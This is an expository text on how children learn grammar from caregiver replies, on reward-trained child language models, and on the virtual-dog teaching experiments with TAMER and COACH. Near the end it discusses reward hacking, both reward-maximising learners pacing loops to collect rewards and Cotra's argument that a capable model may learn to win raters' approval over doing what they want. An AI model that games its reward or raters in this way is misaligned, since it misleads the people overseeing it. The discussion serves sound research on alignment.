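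An invented example shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose a narrow grammar allows ten sentences, a broad one allows the same ten plus ten more, and all the sentences in each grammar are equally common. A sentence from the shared ten has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow grammar and 1/20 under the broad one, so each one the child hears doubles the odds in favour of the narrow grammar. If the odds start even, seven in a row raise them to 128 to 1. Real sentences are far from equally common, and a rare but correct form would go unheard just as "goed" does. Still, the learner in this example makes progress without anyone responding to its errors.

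In *One model for the learning of language*, Yang and Piantadosi (2022) built a learner with no knowledge specific to language and found that it could acquire key pieces of natural language from relatively few example sentences. This weakens the argument that grammar must be innate because children don't receive corrections. It doesn't establish whether parents' replies help children, but researchers can partly answer that question using transcripts.

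### What parents do after an error

In 1984 Kathy Hirsh-Pasek, Rebecca Treiman and Maita Schneiderman looked at parents' repetitions instead of their approval. Mothers of two-year-olds repeated about 21% of their children's ungrammatical sentences and 12% of the grammatical ones, and often corrected the error when they repeated an ungrammatical sentence. The researchers didn't find this difference in repetition rates among mothers of older children. Two years later Marty Demetras, Kathryn Post and Catherine Snow reported that parents asked for clarification more often after a badly formed sentence and carried on the conversation more often after a well-formed one.

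A recast is an adult's corrected repetition of a child's sentence. Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark studied these replies, which they called reformulations, in recordings of five children aged two to four, three learning English and two learning French. The adults reformulated sentences with errors more often than they repeated sentences without them, and they reformulated mistakes in pronunciation, word endings, word choice and syntax at similar rates. The children sometimes showed that they had noticed the correction by repeating the corrected part, saying "yeah", or objecting when the adult had misunderstood them.

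Five children are still a small sample, and judging sentences by hand is slow. Nikolaus, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Annotation of Grammaticality in Child-Caregiver Conversations*, trained a language model to make the judgement. Fourtassi's (2026) talk on this line of research, *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback*, describes how three people first labelled the children's sentences in 20 transcripts as grammatical or ungrammatical in context. Context matters because "in the garden" is a fine answer to "where?" but an odd way to begin a conversation. The model then labelled 276,200 utterances by 321 children, and the share of grammatical ones rose steadily with age.

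Large collections of transcripts confirm that parents' replies carry some information about grammar. Nikolaus, Prévot and Fourtassi (2023) found in *Communicative Feedback in Response to Children's Grammatical Errors* that parents were more likely to acknowledge a grammatical utterance, with a word such as "okay", and more likely to ask for clarification after an ungrammatical one. Children's next attempts were also more grammatical after such a request. Fourtassi illustrates this with a child who says "Need some milk", hears "Hm?" and tries again with "I need some milk".

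The parent may have said "Hm?" because the child left out the subject "I", or because the tap was running and the parent didn't hear the sentence. An earlier study of 326 children aged 10 months to four years, *Communicative Feedback as a Mechanism Supporting the Production of Intelligible Speech* (Nikolaus, Prévot and Fourtassi, 2022), estimated that the odds of a parent asking for clarification were roughly three times as high after an unintelligible utterance as after an intelligible one. A child who treats every "Hm?" as a complaint about grammar will therefore often be wrong.

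The same study describes how parents can reply in more ways as children grow. A parent can respond promptly to babble and ask "What?" after an unintelligible word, but can recast a sentence only after guessing what the child meant. Children therefore get recasts, the most specific feedback, only after they have learned to make themselves understood.

### How many replies a child would need

Gary Marcus argued in 1993 that parents' replies, which he called noisy feedback, are too weak to explain how children stop making grammatical errors. He calculated that a child would have to repeat a sentence word for word more than 85 times to decide from the replies that it was ungrammatical.

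The reasoning is easy to reconstruct with the 1984 percentages. Suppose a child says the same sentence $n$ times and the parent repeats it $k$ times. With $q_0 = 0.21$ for the share of ungrammatical sentences that a parent repeats and $q_1 = 0.12$ for grammatical ones, a child who starts out undecided should put the odds that the sentence is ungrammatical at

$$\left(\frac{q_0}{q_1}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}\right)^{n-k} \approx 1.75^{\,k}\times 0.90^{\,n-k}.$$

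If a child starts out 50% sure that a sentence is ungrammatical, one repetition by the parent raises that estimate to 64%, and one ordinary reply lowers it to 47%. When the sentence is ungrammatical, about one reply in five is a repetition, and the logarithm of the odds grows by an average of only 0.032 per reply. Being 99% sure requires odds of 99 to 1, whose logarithm is about 4.6, so the child would need around 140 replies. This number varies with the study and with how sure the child has to be. For 95% certainty, it falls to about 90 replies, which is close to Marcus's figure.

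Children hardly ever say the same sentence 140 times, but they make the same kind of error very often. For example, "He a girl", "that a lion" and "Daddy tired" all lack a form of the verb "be". If a child made this error 50 times a day and pooled the replies to all such sentences, it would have 140 replies in under three days.

Pooling only works if the child groups the sentences by the right feature, and the replies don't show which feature that is. Besides lacking "be", "He a girl" is three words long, starts with a pronoun, and calls a woman "he". A child who pooled replies to sentences starting with "he" would learn little, because many of those sentences are correct. This is the credit assignment problem again, and how damaging Marcus's calculation is depends on how children solve it. If they already suspect that "be" is the problem, noisy replies could settle the question within a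 week, but children who don't know which feature to suspect are much worse off.

Marcus also argued that no type of noisy feedback reaches every child at every age for every type of error, although nearly all children learn to speak grammatically. The 1984 study supports this, since only the mothers of two-year-olds repeated ungrammatical sentences more often than grammatical ones. This is a good argument that children do not need such feedback, but it could still help those who receive it.

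His other objection was that the pattern may be an artefact of how researchers define the replies. Adults nearly always speak grammatically, so a child's sentence that an adult repeats exactly was almost certainly grammatical, whatever the adult intended. A recast, by definition, can only follow an error. The objection seems right about the parents, who may not be reacting to grammar at all, but it matters less to a learner. A child who can tell an exact repetition from an altered one can use the correlation equally well whether it exists because adults speak correctly or because they want to teach.

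### A correct form straight after the error

In his contrast theory, published in 1997, Matthew Saxton argued that a parent's reply matters because it gives the correct form immediately after the child has used the wrong one for the same meaning. If a child says "he goed home" and her father replies, "Yes, he went home", his sentence differs from hers in only one word, so she can find the error by comparing the two. Saxton thought that researchers on both sides had missed this because they treated the reply as a judgment of the child's sentence and asked how reliable that judgment was.

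The theory also explains why hearing "went" right after saying "goed" might help a child more than hearing it elsewhere. A child who hears "went" in a bedtime story learns that the word exists, but she can still think "goed" is a possible alternative. When an adult immediately replaces her "goed" with "went", she has reason to think the adult would not have said "goed" there. Saxton uses the term "negative evidence" only for this sequence of error and correct form.

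He tested the idea with 36 children, aged five on average, and six invented verbs with irregular past tenses. Because the verbs were invented, no child could have known the correct forms beforehand. Each child heard the correct past tense of some verbs straight after making an error with them, and of other verbs without having made an error first. The children used the correct form more often, and persisted in fewer errors, when they had heard it straight after a mistake.

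Children heard the same words in both conditions, so the experiment isolates the effect of the correct form's position, much as Goldstein and Schwade's babbling experiment isolated the effect of the timing of a mother's speech. But it measured only immediate effects, and a child who has just heard a correction may repeat it without having given up the error. In a second experiment, in 1998, Saxton and colleagues followed children for about five weeks and still found that they improved more on the verbs that adults had corrected.

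The effect is less consistent outside the laboratory. Saxton, Phillip Backley and Clare Gallaway recorded 12 two-year-olds in ordinary conversation and again 12 weeks later, and examined 13 types of grammatical error. For three of the types, children who had received more corrections improved more. Correct examples that didn't follow an error were not associated with improvement for any type. Thirteen independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or more positive results by luck only about 2% of the time, so the association is probably not just luck. But it appeared for only three types of error, and the children who received more corrections may have differed in other ways.

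A request for clarification contains no correct form, so contrast theory gives it a smaller role. "Hm?" can prompt a child who left out the subject to say "I need some milk", if the child already knows that the sentence needs one. It cannot supply an irregular past tense that the child has never heard. Saxton, Carmel Houston-Price and Natasha Dawson called the idea that these requests prompt children to use forms they already know the prompt hypothesis. It would explain the better second attempts in the transcripts as children using existing knowledge.

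If Saxton is right, Marcus's calculation applies to only some of the feedback parents give. A child who says "goed" and hears "went" in reply doesn't need to collect 85 replies. But the child has to recognise the reply as a correction, and adults often rephrase correct sentences too. If a child says "he went home" and a parent replies "Yes, he's back at his house", the child should not conclude that "went" was wrong.

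### Training small models on parents' replies

Children get all these kinds of reply at once, and it would be unethical to ask parents to withhold one kind for a year. Some researchers therefore use small language models as stand-ins for children. They first train a model on transcripts of parents' speech, which gives it something like a child's exposure to language. Then they reward the model's own sentences in a way that imitates one kind of reply, and check whether its grammar improves.

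In *Wanting to be Understood*, Xu, Ralston and colleagues (2025) gave the parent's role to Gemini, Google's language model. Their child model had about 2.9 million parameters and had been trained on some 725,000 words of speech to infants up to 12 months old. It held 25-turn conversations with Gemini about scenes such as playing with a box of textured objects. Gemini scored each of the child model's utterances from 0 to 100 for how easy it was to understand, and this score served as the reward. Training on this reward made the child model more intelligible and its speech more like that of real children, but did not consistently improve its syntax.

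This is roughly what one would expect from the reward, because the scoring instructions allowed an ungrammatical utterance to count as intelligible, so "want milk" could score very well. Like Eve's mother, the simulated parent responded to what the child was trying to convey. The gain in intelligibility is also somewhat less impressive than it sounds, because Gemini's scores were used both to train the model and to evaluate it. GPT-4's ratings of 125 of the utterances agreed only moderately with Gemini's (a correlation of 0.57).

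In *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, Nikolaus and Fourtassi (2026) instead based the reward on real parents' replies. They trained a reward model on transcripts to predict whether a parent would respond to a child's utterance with a clarification request. They then took a language model trained on a large amount of speech to children and trained it further to produce sentences unlikely to prompt such a request. It produced more grammatical sentences than the same model without this extra training, but its scores on standard tests of grammatical knowledge did not improve.

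In September 2026, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi extended the method to four kinds of reply in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* Their child models were tiny two-layer versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained these on 100,000, one million or ten million words of parents' speech from CHILDES, a public collection of transcripts, then automatically labelled parents' replies in the same collection.

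The first kind of reply was communicative feedback, which covers clarification requests and acknowledgments. Structural alignment, in which a parent reuses the child's sentence frame, was scored using pairs of neighbouring parts of speech. For example, "The dog is big" contains the pairs determiner-noun, noun-auxiliary and auxiliary-adjective. The score is the number of pairs that the child's sentence and the parent's reply share, divided by the number of pairs in whichever has more. Another language model measured semantic contingency, or staying on topic, as the similarity in meaning between the two sentences. Affective feedback was the probability that a reply expressed emotions such as approval or warmth.

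For each kind, a reward model learned to predict the score of the parent's reply from the child's sentence alone. Sentences that parents tend to answer warmly received high predicted scores. The child model then wrote sentences and was trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), using the predicted scores as rewards. PPO is a version of the reward update described earlier that limits how much the model changes at each step. In this stage, the child model received only the scores, not the replies.

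Liu and colleagues had each model write up to 10,000 utterances per run and labelled their grammaticality automatically, as described above. At 100,000 words, the models produced too many non-words for the results to mean much. At the two larger sizes, the probability that an utterance was grammatical changed as follows compared with models that had read only parents' speech, after adjusting for sentence length and the rate of non-words.

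| Reply that the reward imitates | 1 million words | 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse of the child's sentence frame | +.077 | +.060 |
| Clarification requests (fewer is better) | +.050 | +.031 |
| Acknowledgments | +.017 (not significant) | +.017 (not significant) |
| Warm or approving replies | -.038 | -.031 |
| On-topic replies | -.092 | -.061 |

A change of +.077 means about eight more grammatical utterances per hundred. A second measure, based on a grammar-correction program, showed broadly the same trends.

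The result for warm replies fits what Brown and Hanlon reported. If approval depends on what a child says and not how they say it, a learner who seeks approval has no reason to become more grammatical. This learner became slightly less grammatical, perhaps because the reward also made its sentences longer, which gave it more chances for error, although the statistical model should have removed most of that effect.

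Frame reuse probably works because competent speakers are more likely to reuse a child's words and patterns when they are well formed. Liu and colleagues make this point, and Marcus gave the same reason when he warned of an artefact. If a child says "the dog is big", a parent may answer "the cat is small", and the two sentences share all three pairs. If the child says "dog big", the only pair is noun-adjective. A parent who replies "yes, the dog is big" doesn't use that pair, so the score is zero. The parent doesn't need to be teaching, because the reward in effect measures whether the child's sentence has a shape that adults use.

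The measure of structural alignment is narrower than the idea behind it. Liu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a child who says "I eat" and a parent who replies, "Mommy eats too". Since "I" is a pronoun and "Mommy" a noun, the two sentences share no pair of word types and would probably score zero. There is also little evidence that two-year-olds find it rewarding when a parent reuses their sentence frame. The experiment shows that parents' replies contain information that one kind of learner can use when someone else has already extracted it.

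### Why on-topic replies may reinforce errors

Using on-topic replies as the reward did the most damage. Liu and colleagues had expected it to help, because parents can reply on topic only if they have understood, and they understand well-formed sentences more easily. The researchers suggest that recasts caused the damage.

Suppose a child says "he a lion" and her father replies with a recast, "Yes, he is a lion". His reply means almost the same as her sentence, so it gets a very high score for staying on topic. If she had said "he is a lion", he would have had nothing to fix and might have asked what lions eat, which is still about lions but less similar to her sentence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that recasts score 0.9, other replies score 0.5, and parents recast half of all errors. Ungrammatical sentences then average 0.7 and grammatical ones 0.5. Grammaticality and reward covary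 negatively, so the training pushes the model towards errors.

The samples that Liu and colleagues print from this model include "he a lion" and "a big flower red". The researchers have not tested the explanation directly, and the samples are also consistent with a different one. The reward led the model to use more content words, such as nouns and adjectives, than the original model did. A similarity measure is likely to respond mainly to such words, so a model trained to score highly on it might drop "is" and "the" simply because they add little to the score. Repeating the experiment without recasts in the training data would help tell the two explanations apart.

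If recasts are the cause, the same reply has opposite effects on the child and the model. A child who compares "he is a lion" with her own sentence can see which word was missing. The model received only a high score, which reinforced sentences like "he a lion". The experiment illustrates how much information a recast loses when it is reduced to a score, but it doesn't test Saxton's theory, because it removes the corrected sentence on which the theory depends.

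### Better sentences and unchanged test scores

Researchers usually test a language model's grammar with minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, with only one sentence being grammatical. Fourtassi's example is "The dogs in the park are jumping" and "The dog in the park are jumping". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Liu and colleagues used two large sets of these pairs, BLiMP and Zorro, a version of BLiMP for models trained on speech to children. None of the four kinds of reply reliably improved the scores on either set.

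The models may therefore have raised their share of grammatical sentences without learning any grammar, by writing more of the simple sentences they already got right. The model rewarded for frame reuse produced sentences like "he is a turtle", "i am a monkey" and "so that is a duck". Terrace and colleagues raised the same possibility about babbling when they suggested that mothers' replies made some of an infant's existing sounds more frequent. Liu and colleagues added terms to the training to keep the models' language varied and accounted for sentence length in the analysis, but neither step rules out a shift towards simple types of sentence.

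They also trained a reward model to recognise ungrammatical sentences directly, as an ideal teacher would. The child models trained with it improved both in the sentences they produced and on the minimal pairs, which shows that rewards can raise the test scores. But this comparison doesn't settle the matter, because the ideal reward model had learned from the sentences in BLiMP and Zorro, the same ones used to test the child models.

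The tests may also be a poor match for what the models practised. Fourtassi reports that at least 40% of children's errors are omissions of a required element, as in "need some milk", whereas BLiMP and Zorro mostly test other things. Reward training acts only on sentences that the model produces. If it writes "he a lion" but hardly ever writes anything like "the dog in the park are jumping", even a perfect teacher would rarely get to correct the second kind of error. Liu and colleagues propose building new minimal pairs from the errors that children and models make. If a model came to prefer "he is a lion" to "he a lion", and did so with nouns and pronouns absent from the rewarded sentences, it would have learned something about the verb "be" from parents' replies.

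## People training virtual dogs with rewards and punishments

Someone who gives a dog a biscuit for coming when called is deliberately teaching it, whereas parents who answer a toddler are usually just having a conversation. Psychologists call praise, reward, scolding or punishment given for an act, without an explanation, evaluative feedback. One dog may come next time because it wants another biscuit, while another may come because it took the biscuit as a sign that coming was the right thing to do. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested which of these two kinds of learner people's feedback suits.

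The difference hardly matters if the task is a single act, such as pressing a lever, because both dogs will press it. But in a task with several steps, a dog that wants biscuits may keep repeating the early steps to earn more of them and never finish.

### Maximising reward and inferring the target

Ho and colleagues describe both kinds of learner mathematically. A learner in state $s$ (for a dog, the tile it is standing on) takes an action $a$, and the teacher responds with feedback $f$, which ranges from -1 (strong punishment) to 1 (strong reward). The policy $\pi$ is again the learner's rule for choosing actions.

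A reward-maximising learner treats feedback as something to collect. It values an action by the feedback it gets now plus the most it can expect to get afterwards, and picks the action with the highest value:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = f_t + \max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\gamma f_{t+1} + \gamma^2 f_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t,a_t\big], \qquad \pi_{\text{RM}}(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a).$$

The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a biscuit two steps away is worth 0.81 of a biscuit now.

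An inferring learner, which Ho and colleagues call "action-signaling", treats feedback as evidence about the policy $\pi^*$ that the teacher wants it to learn. After a history of actions and feedback $h_t$, it computes

$$P(\pi^* \mid h_t) \propto P(\pi^*)\prod_{i=0}^{t} P(f_i \mid s_i,a_i,\pi^*), \qquad \pi_{\text{AS}}(s) = \arg\max_a \sum_{\pi^*} P(a \mid \pi^*,s)\,P(\pi^* \mid h_t).$$

The first formula multiplies how plausible each target policy was beforehand by how likely each piece of feedback would be if that policy were the target. In the second, $P(a \mid \pi^*,s)$ is 1 if the policy chooses $a$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise, so the learner takes the action that the target policy most probably chooses.

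A small invented example shows how the two can come apart. A path to a house has two tiles, and the dog starts on the first. Its owner gives it 1 for stepping forward to the second tile, 1 for entering the house, which ends the session, and -0.5 for stepping back. With a discount rate of 0.9, going straight in is worth $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$. If the dog instead goes back and forth forever, the value $V$ of doing so satisfies

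$$V = 1 - 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.81V,$$

which gives $V = 0.55/0.19$, or about 2.9. A reward-maximising dog will therefore never enter the house. This is a positive reward cycle, a loop that brings the learner back to where it started with a net gain, so that it earns more by going round again than by doing the task.

The owner can break the loop by punishing the backward step more. If the punishment is $c$, the loop is worth $(1 - 0.9c)/0.19$, which falls below 1.9 once $c$ is more than about 0.71. She could also reward the dog only for entering the house. A less patient dog, with a discount rate below about 0.82, would go in without either change.

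A dog that infers which actions are correct can learn from the original feedback. In their later experiments, Ho and colleagues assume that feedback $f$ has probability $1/(1+e^{-2f})$ if the action was correct and $1/(1+e^{2f})$ if it wasn't, so each piece of feedback multiplies the odds that the action was correct by $e^{2f}$. Suppose the dog on the second tile initially thinks that entering the house and stepping back are equally likely to be correct. A reward of 1 for entering and a punishment of -0.5 for stepping back raise the odds that entering is correct to $e^{3}$, or about 20 to 1.

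### Rewards for single steps

The experiments used a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog started at the bottom left, the tile at the top right led into the house, and the four tiles at the bottom right were a garden. Participants had to teach the dog to reach the house along the path, which took four steps: up, up, right and right.

In Experiment 1a, 39 people recruited online watched 24 dogs take one step each, covering every possible move. Each dog appeared only once, so participants couldn't respond to its earlier behaviour. They gave feedback on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock to treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

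The largest loop that Ho and colleagues examined goes up, up and right along the path, then down, down and left through the garden back to the start. The feedback for its six steps added up to +1.20 on average (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.61). A reward-maximising dog could therefore keep repeating the loop, because the rewards on the path outweighed the punishment in the garden.

This sum assumes that a scolding is exactly as bad for a dog as praise is good. Ho and colleagues therefore asked participants what they thought a dog would prefer. For example, 35 of the 39 thought it would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing. The researchers counted a loop through the garden as positive only if the participant's answers implied that a dog would prefer that mix of scoldings and praise to nothing. They counted going back and forth between two path tiles as positive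 if the participant had rewarded both steps. By this standard, 36 of the 39 produced at least one positive reward cycle.

The participants taught in different ways. One group of 15 mostly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, which is consistent with using feedback to signal which actions are right. Another 16 rewarded the dog for stepping onto any permitted tile, even when walking away from the house. The remaining eight fell into smaller groups.

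Most of the 16 had understood the task, since 11 mentioned getting to the house when they described it beforehand. Ho and colleagues suggest that these teachers may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path first, or expected it to recognise path and garden as two types of tile. Either way, they rewarded the dog for where it stood rather than which way it was going. A learner that took the rewards as judgments of direction would conclude that walking backwards was fine. The teachers' behaviour is evidence against the idea that people set up incentives for a reward-maximiser, but it doesn't fit the simple inferring model either.

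The scale might also have mixed two kinds of feedback, because a shock is physically unpleasant while a scolding is mostly a message. In Experiment 1b, 40 people used a scale of shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and another 40 used only scolding and praise. The results were nearly the same, with 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second producing positive cycles.

### Rewards for a dog that improves

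A teacher might reward early steps generously at first and cut back once the dog has learned them, which would remove the loops. Experiment 2 tested this with one dog whose improvement the researchers had programmed in advance. Participants believed they were training it, but their feedback had no effect.

In Experiment 2a, 37 people trained the dog for eight game days. It performed perfectly on the sixth and seventh days, then walked the six-step loop on the eighth. People's feedback for the loop still averaged +0.67. In Experiment 2b, 41 people saw seven perfect days before the loop, and their feedback for it averaged only +0.19, which was not distinguishable from zero.

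Teachers did reduce their rewards, but slowly. At the end of Experiment 2b, they were still giving correct steps along the path about 0.43 out of a maximum of 1. Ho and colleagues point out that the dog walked only one loop, so other loops may still have earned it a net positive reward. They add that a teacher who wanted to remove the loop could have made its value clearly negative. Even so, this is weaker evidence against the incentive account than Experiment 1, because the loop's value was falling and might have become negative with more days.

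### Learners that respond to the teacher

In Experiment 3, the learners changed in response to the feedback. Each of its three parts had 180 participants, who each trained one of six learning programs for ten game days of up to ten steps each. Two of the programs were inferring learners with different initial beliefs about the target. The other four maximised reward. Two of these were model-free and learned the value of each action by trial and error. The other two were model-based and had a model of how the tiles connected, which they used to plan ahead.

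| Part | Learner shown to the teacher | Random exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 3a | Dog | On 20% of steps |
| 3b | Dog | None |
| 3c | Four-year-old boy on his way to the bathroom | On 20% of steps |

Participants could generally teach every program to stay on the path, but only the inferring learners consistently learned to finish. The reward-maximisers often walked up and down the path collecting rewards. The model-based learners, which were better at maximising reward, were harder to teach than the model-free ones. If teachers had been setting up good incentives, the better maximisers should have learned the task faster.

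Reward-maximisers could learn the task. Ho and colleagues also simulated teachers who gave rewards only for entering the house and punished steps into the garden or backwards along the path. All six programs eventually learned from these teachers.

Human teachers did not switch to anything like that strategy. They did not reduce their rewards for early steps more when the learner was exploiting those rewards in any of the three parts. In part 3a, they even gave slightly larger rewards to the model-based learners than to the model-free ones. They had a reason to adapt, because the instructions tied their bonus to how well the learner did on its own afterwards.

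These results establish fairly well that people's feedback suits a learner that infers what they want better than one that maximises reward. What people believe about dogs is less certain. A real dog gets tired or bored, and may want to go indoors anyway, so an owner who rewards every good step may never see the dog keep pacing the path to collect more rewards. The programs had no such motives. The participants also had only ten short sessions, and more training might have taught some of them to give rewards only when the dog reached the door.

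### Algorithms built for human teachers

Computer scientists had already run into this problem when they let people train programs by reward. They tried three main solutions. These are now mostly of historical interest, but they show how much a designer has to assume about the teacher.

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in 2009. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program learns a function $\hat{H}(s,a)$ that predicts the trainer's feedback, then takes the action with the highest prediction. TAMER ignores later rewards, as if the discount rate were zero. On the second tile of the invented path, it predicts feedback of 1 for entering the house and -0.5 for stepping back, so it enters.

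This removes the incentive to loop, but it doesn't help with teachers who reward any permitted tile, since steps in both directions can then have the same predicted feedback. Ho and colleagues also mention that a program that considers only immediate feedback can't use what it has learned to plan ahead. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a later version, VI-TAMER, that adds up future rewards with a discount rate close to 1. This lets the program plan ahead, but with feedback like that in the dog experiments, it would also bring back the incentive to loop.

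Trainers respond with a delay, so TAMER also has to decide which action a response is about. Warnell and colleagues assume that feedback arrives between 0.2 and 4 seconds after the act, with every delay in that range equally likely. Each recent action gets a weight $w$ equal to the probability that the trainer meant it, and the program adjusts $\hat{H}$ to reduce

$$w\,\big[\hat{H}(s,a) - h\big]^2,$$

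where $h$ is the feedback. An action that lasted half a second and falls entirely within the window gets a weight of 0.5/3.8, or about 0.13. As with babbling, this narrows down the act but not its features. The method worked well on the Atari game *Bowling*, where 15 minutes of feedback produced a program that outplayed its human trainers.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed that people's feedback on a step depends on how the learner behaved before, whereas TAMER assumes that the same step always deserves the same feedback. The researchers told participants that a virtual dog was already bad, alright or good at reaching a goal without crossing certain tiles. The dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third, every dog took the same safe but indirect route, and participants rated its first step on a scale from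 -50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 for dogs that had been bad, -18.3 for those that had been alright and -10.8 for those that had been good.

Participants therefore seem to have rated the step partly by comparing it with what they expected of that dog. This comparison resembles the advantage used in training language models, which for a dog is $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, the value of an action minus the value of what the dog usually does. If three actions are worth 0, 1 and 2, the action worth 1 has an advantage of about +1 for a dog that nearly always takes the worst action and about -1 for a dog that nearly always takes the best.

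MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this idea. It puts the trainer's feedback $f$ directly into the place of the advantage:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If the trainer does nothing, the policy stays as it is, so a trainer can stop praising a step once the dog has mastered it. TAMER can unlearn behaviour when praise tapers off, and MacGlashan and colleagues give an example from their work with a robot.

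The teachers in Experiment 2b fit this account only partly. Their rewards shrank as the dog improved, but they were still giving 0.43 after seven perfect days, when an advantage would have been close to zero. COACH also relies on a particular kind of feedback. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave sub-optimally under three types of feedback, including advantage feedback. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for all three.

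### What a teacher's silence means

Teachers differ in whether they respond to correct actions, mistakes or both. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) sorted the trainers in their studies by how often they responded to correct and incorrect actions. Of 227 trainers, 125 usually rewarded correct actions and ignored mistakes, 93 usually responded to both, six usually punished mistakes and ignored correct actions, and three rarely responded at all.

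Their learning program takes these habits into account. It assumes that a trainer misjudges an action with probability $\varepsilon$, stays silent with probability $\mu^+$ after judging it correct, and stays silent with probability $\mu^-$ after judging it incorrect. The probability of silence is then

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-, \qquad P(\text{silence} \mid \text{incorrect}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-.$$

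If a trainer misjudges 5% of actions and stays silent after 10% of the actions they judge correct and 90% of those they judge incorrect, silence has a probability of 0.14 after a correct action and 0.86 after an incorrect one. Silence therefore makes the odds that the action was wrong about six times higher. With a trainer who has the opposite habit, silence is equally strong evidence that the action was right. If the trainer responds to correct and incorrect actions equally often, silence is uninformative. Ho and colleagues' inferring learner always treats neutral feedback as uninformative.

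Loftin and colleagues tested the program on people who were training an animated dog to chase rats from a cornfield. The program learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two programs that treated feedback as a numerical reward. A more advanced version infers the trainer's habits during training from what the trainer does in situations where it has already learned the right action. In a second study, this version learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the basic version. In simulations, a program that assumed the opposite habit usually failed to learn the task.

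Asking teachers to use silence in a particular way can backfire. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues had 26 people judge moves in the video game *Pac-Man*. The people were silent about 30% of the time. On one board, a learning program scored an average of 413 with feedback from people who were given no instructions about silence. It scored only 371 with feedback from people who were told that silence would count as approval, little better than the 354 it scored with no teacher.

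### What followed

Researchers extended these methods to more complex settings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) applied COACH to the video game *Minecraft*, where the program learned from raw images. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes DQN-TAMER, which trains one program on human feedback and another on the game's own reward, then averages their policies. A survey, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), puts TAMER and COACH in different categories. TAMER replaces the task's reward with predicted human feedback, whereas COACH uses feedback to adjust the policy directly.

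Chat models developed from a different approach, used by Paul Christiano and colleagues in 2017, in which people compared examples of a program's behaviour. Warnell and colleagues contrast this approach with their own method, Deep TAMER. The 2017 method needed about 10 million steps in a simulator, whereas Deep TAMER needed a few thousand steps of live training. But comparing examples didn't require a trainer to react within seconds, and it works well for finished pieces of text.

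### A learner that reward only changes

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward training usually produces a learner that neither pursues reward, like the reward-maximising dog, nor interprets it, like the inferring dog. Training uses the reward to alter the learner, much as a chisel shapes wood, by strengthening whatever computations led to the reward. The learner doesn't need to want the reward or even have a concept of it.

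On this account, a dog rewarded with biscuits might learn to walk towards houses, to prefer path tiles, or to turn right at the corner. All three tendencies would have earned the same biscuits. Credit assignment is therefore central, because the dog's later behaviour depends on which of them the training strengthened.

The difference is easiest to see when rewards stop. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Allen, whose mentor praises him for short, clear sentences. Allen keeps writing them after the mentor stops reading his work. A reward-maximiser that keeps learning should eventually drop the habit. The researchers' explanation is that Allen took the praise as information about good writing. A simpler explanation, from Turner's account, is that the praise changed how Allen writes and nothing has changed it back. The REINFORCE update likewise leaves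 every probability unchanged when the reward and the baseline are both zero.

One objection to Turner is that reward training pushes a learner towards the highest reward whether or not the learner wants reward. Suppose a learner on the two-tile path nearly always enters the house but occasionally steps back. Entering at once is worth 1, while stepping back, returning and then entering is worth $-0.5 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.21$. An update based on these sums makes stepping back more likely, however often the learner already does it. With enough training, the learner will pace back and forth just as a reward-maximiser would.

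Turner's reply depends on exploration. If a learner never steps back during training, it never gets rewarded for doing so, and the update can't strengthen something the learner hasn't done. Real training covers only a small part of what a capable system could do, so a proof that assumes unlimited exploration is a poor guide to what the system will learn. This seems right, but it doesn't protect the learner from rewards that it happens to find during training.

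Another objection is that teachers make mistakes. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that a capable model can score higher by working out what its raters will reward than by simply doing what they want, because the two differ wherever the raters are wrong. Training would then favour models that aim at high ratings. Turner's mechanism allows for this, since it can strengthen the thought "what would the rater like?" as easily as any other. But the objection challenges his prediction that reward will not usually become the learner's main goal.

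Turner later clarified that his argument concerns methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. It doesn't apply to a program like Ho and colleagues' model-based learner, which is designed to seek reward by storing an estimate of the teacher's feedback and planning how to get as much of it as possible.

### Which account fits language models

Turner's account best describes the training step for current language models. In REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO, the reward only scales the update to the model's weights and normally isn't part of the model's input. Developers then usually deploy the model with its weights fixed, so it receives no further rewards.

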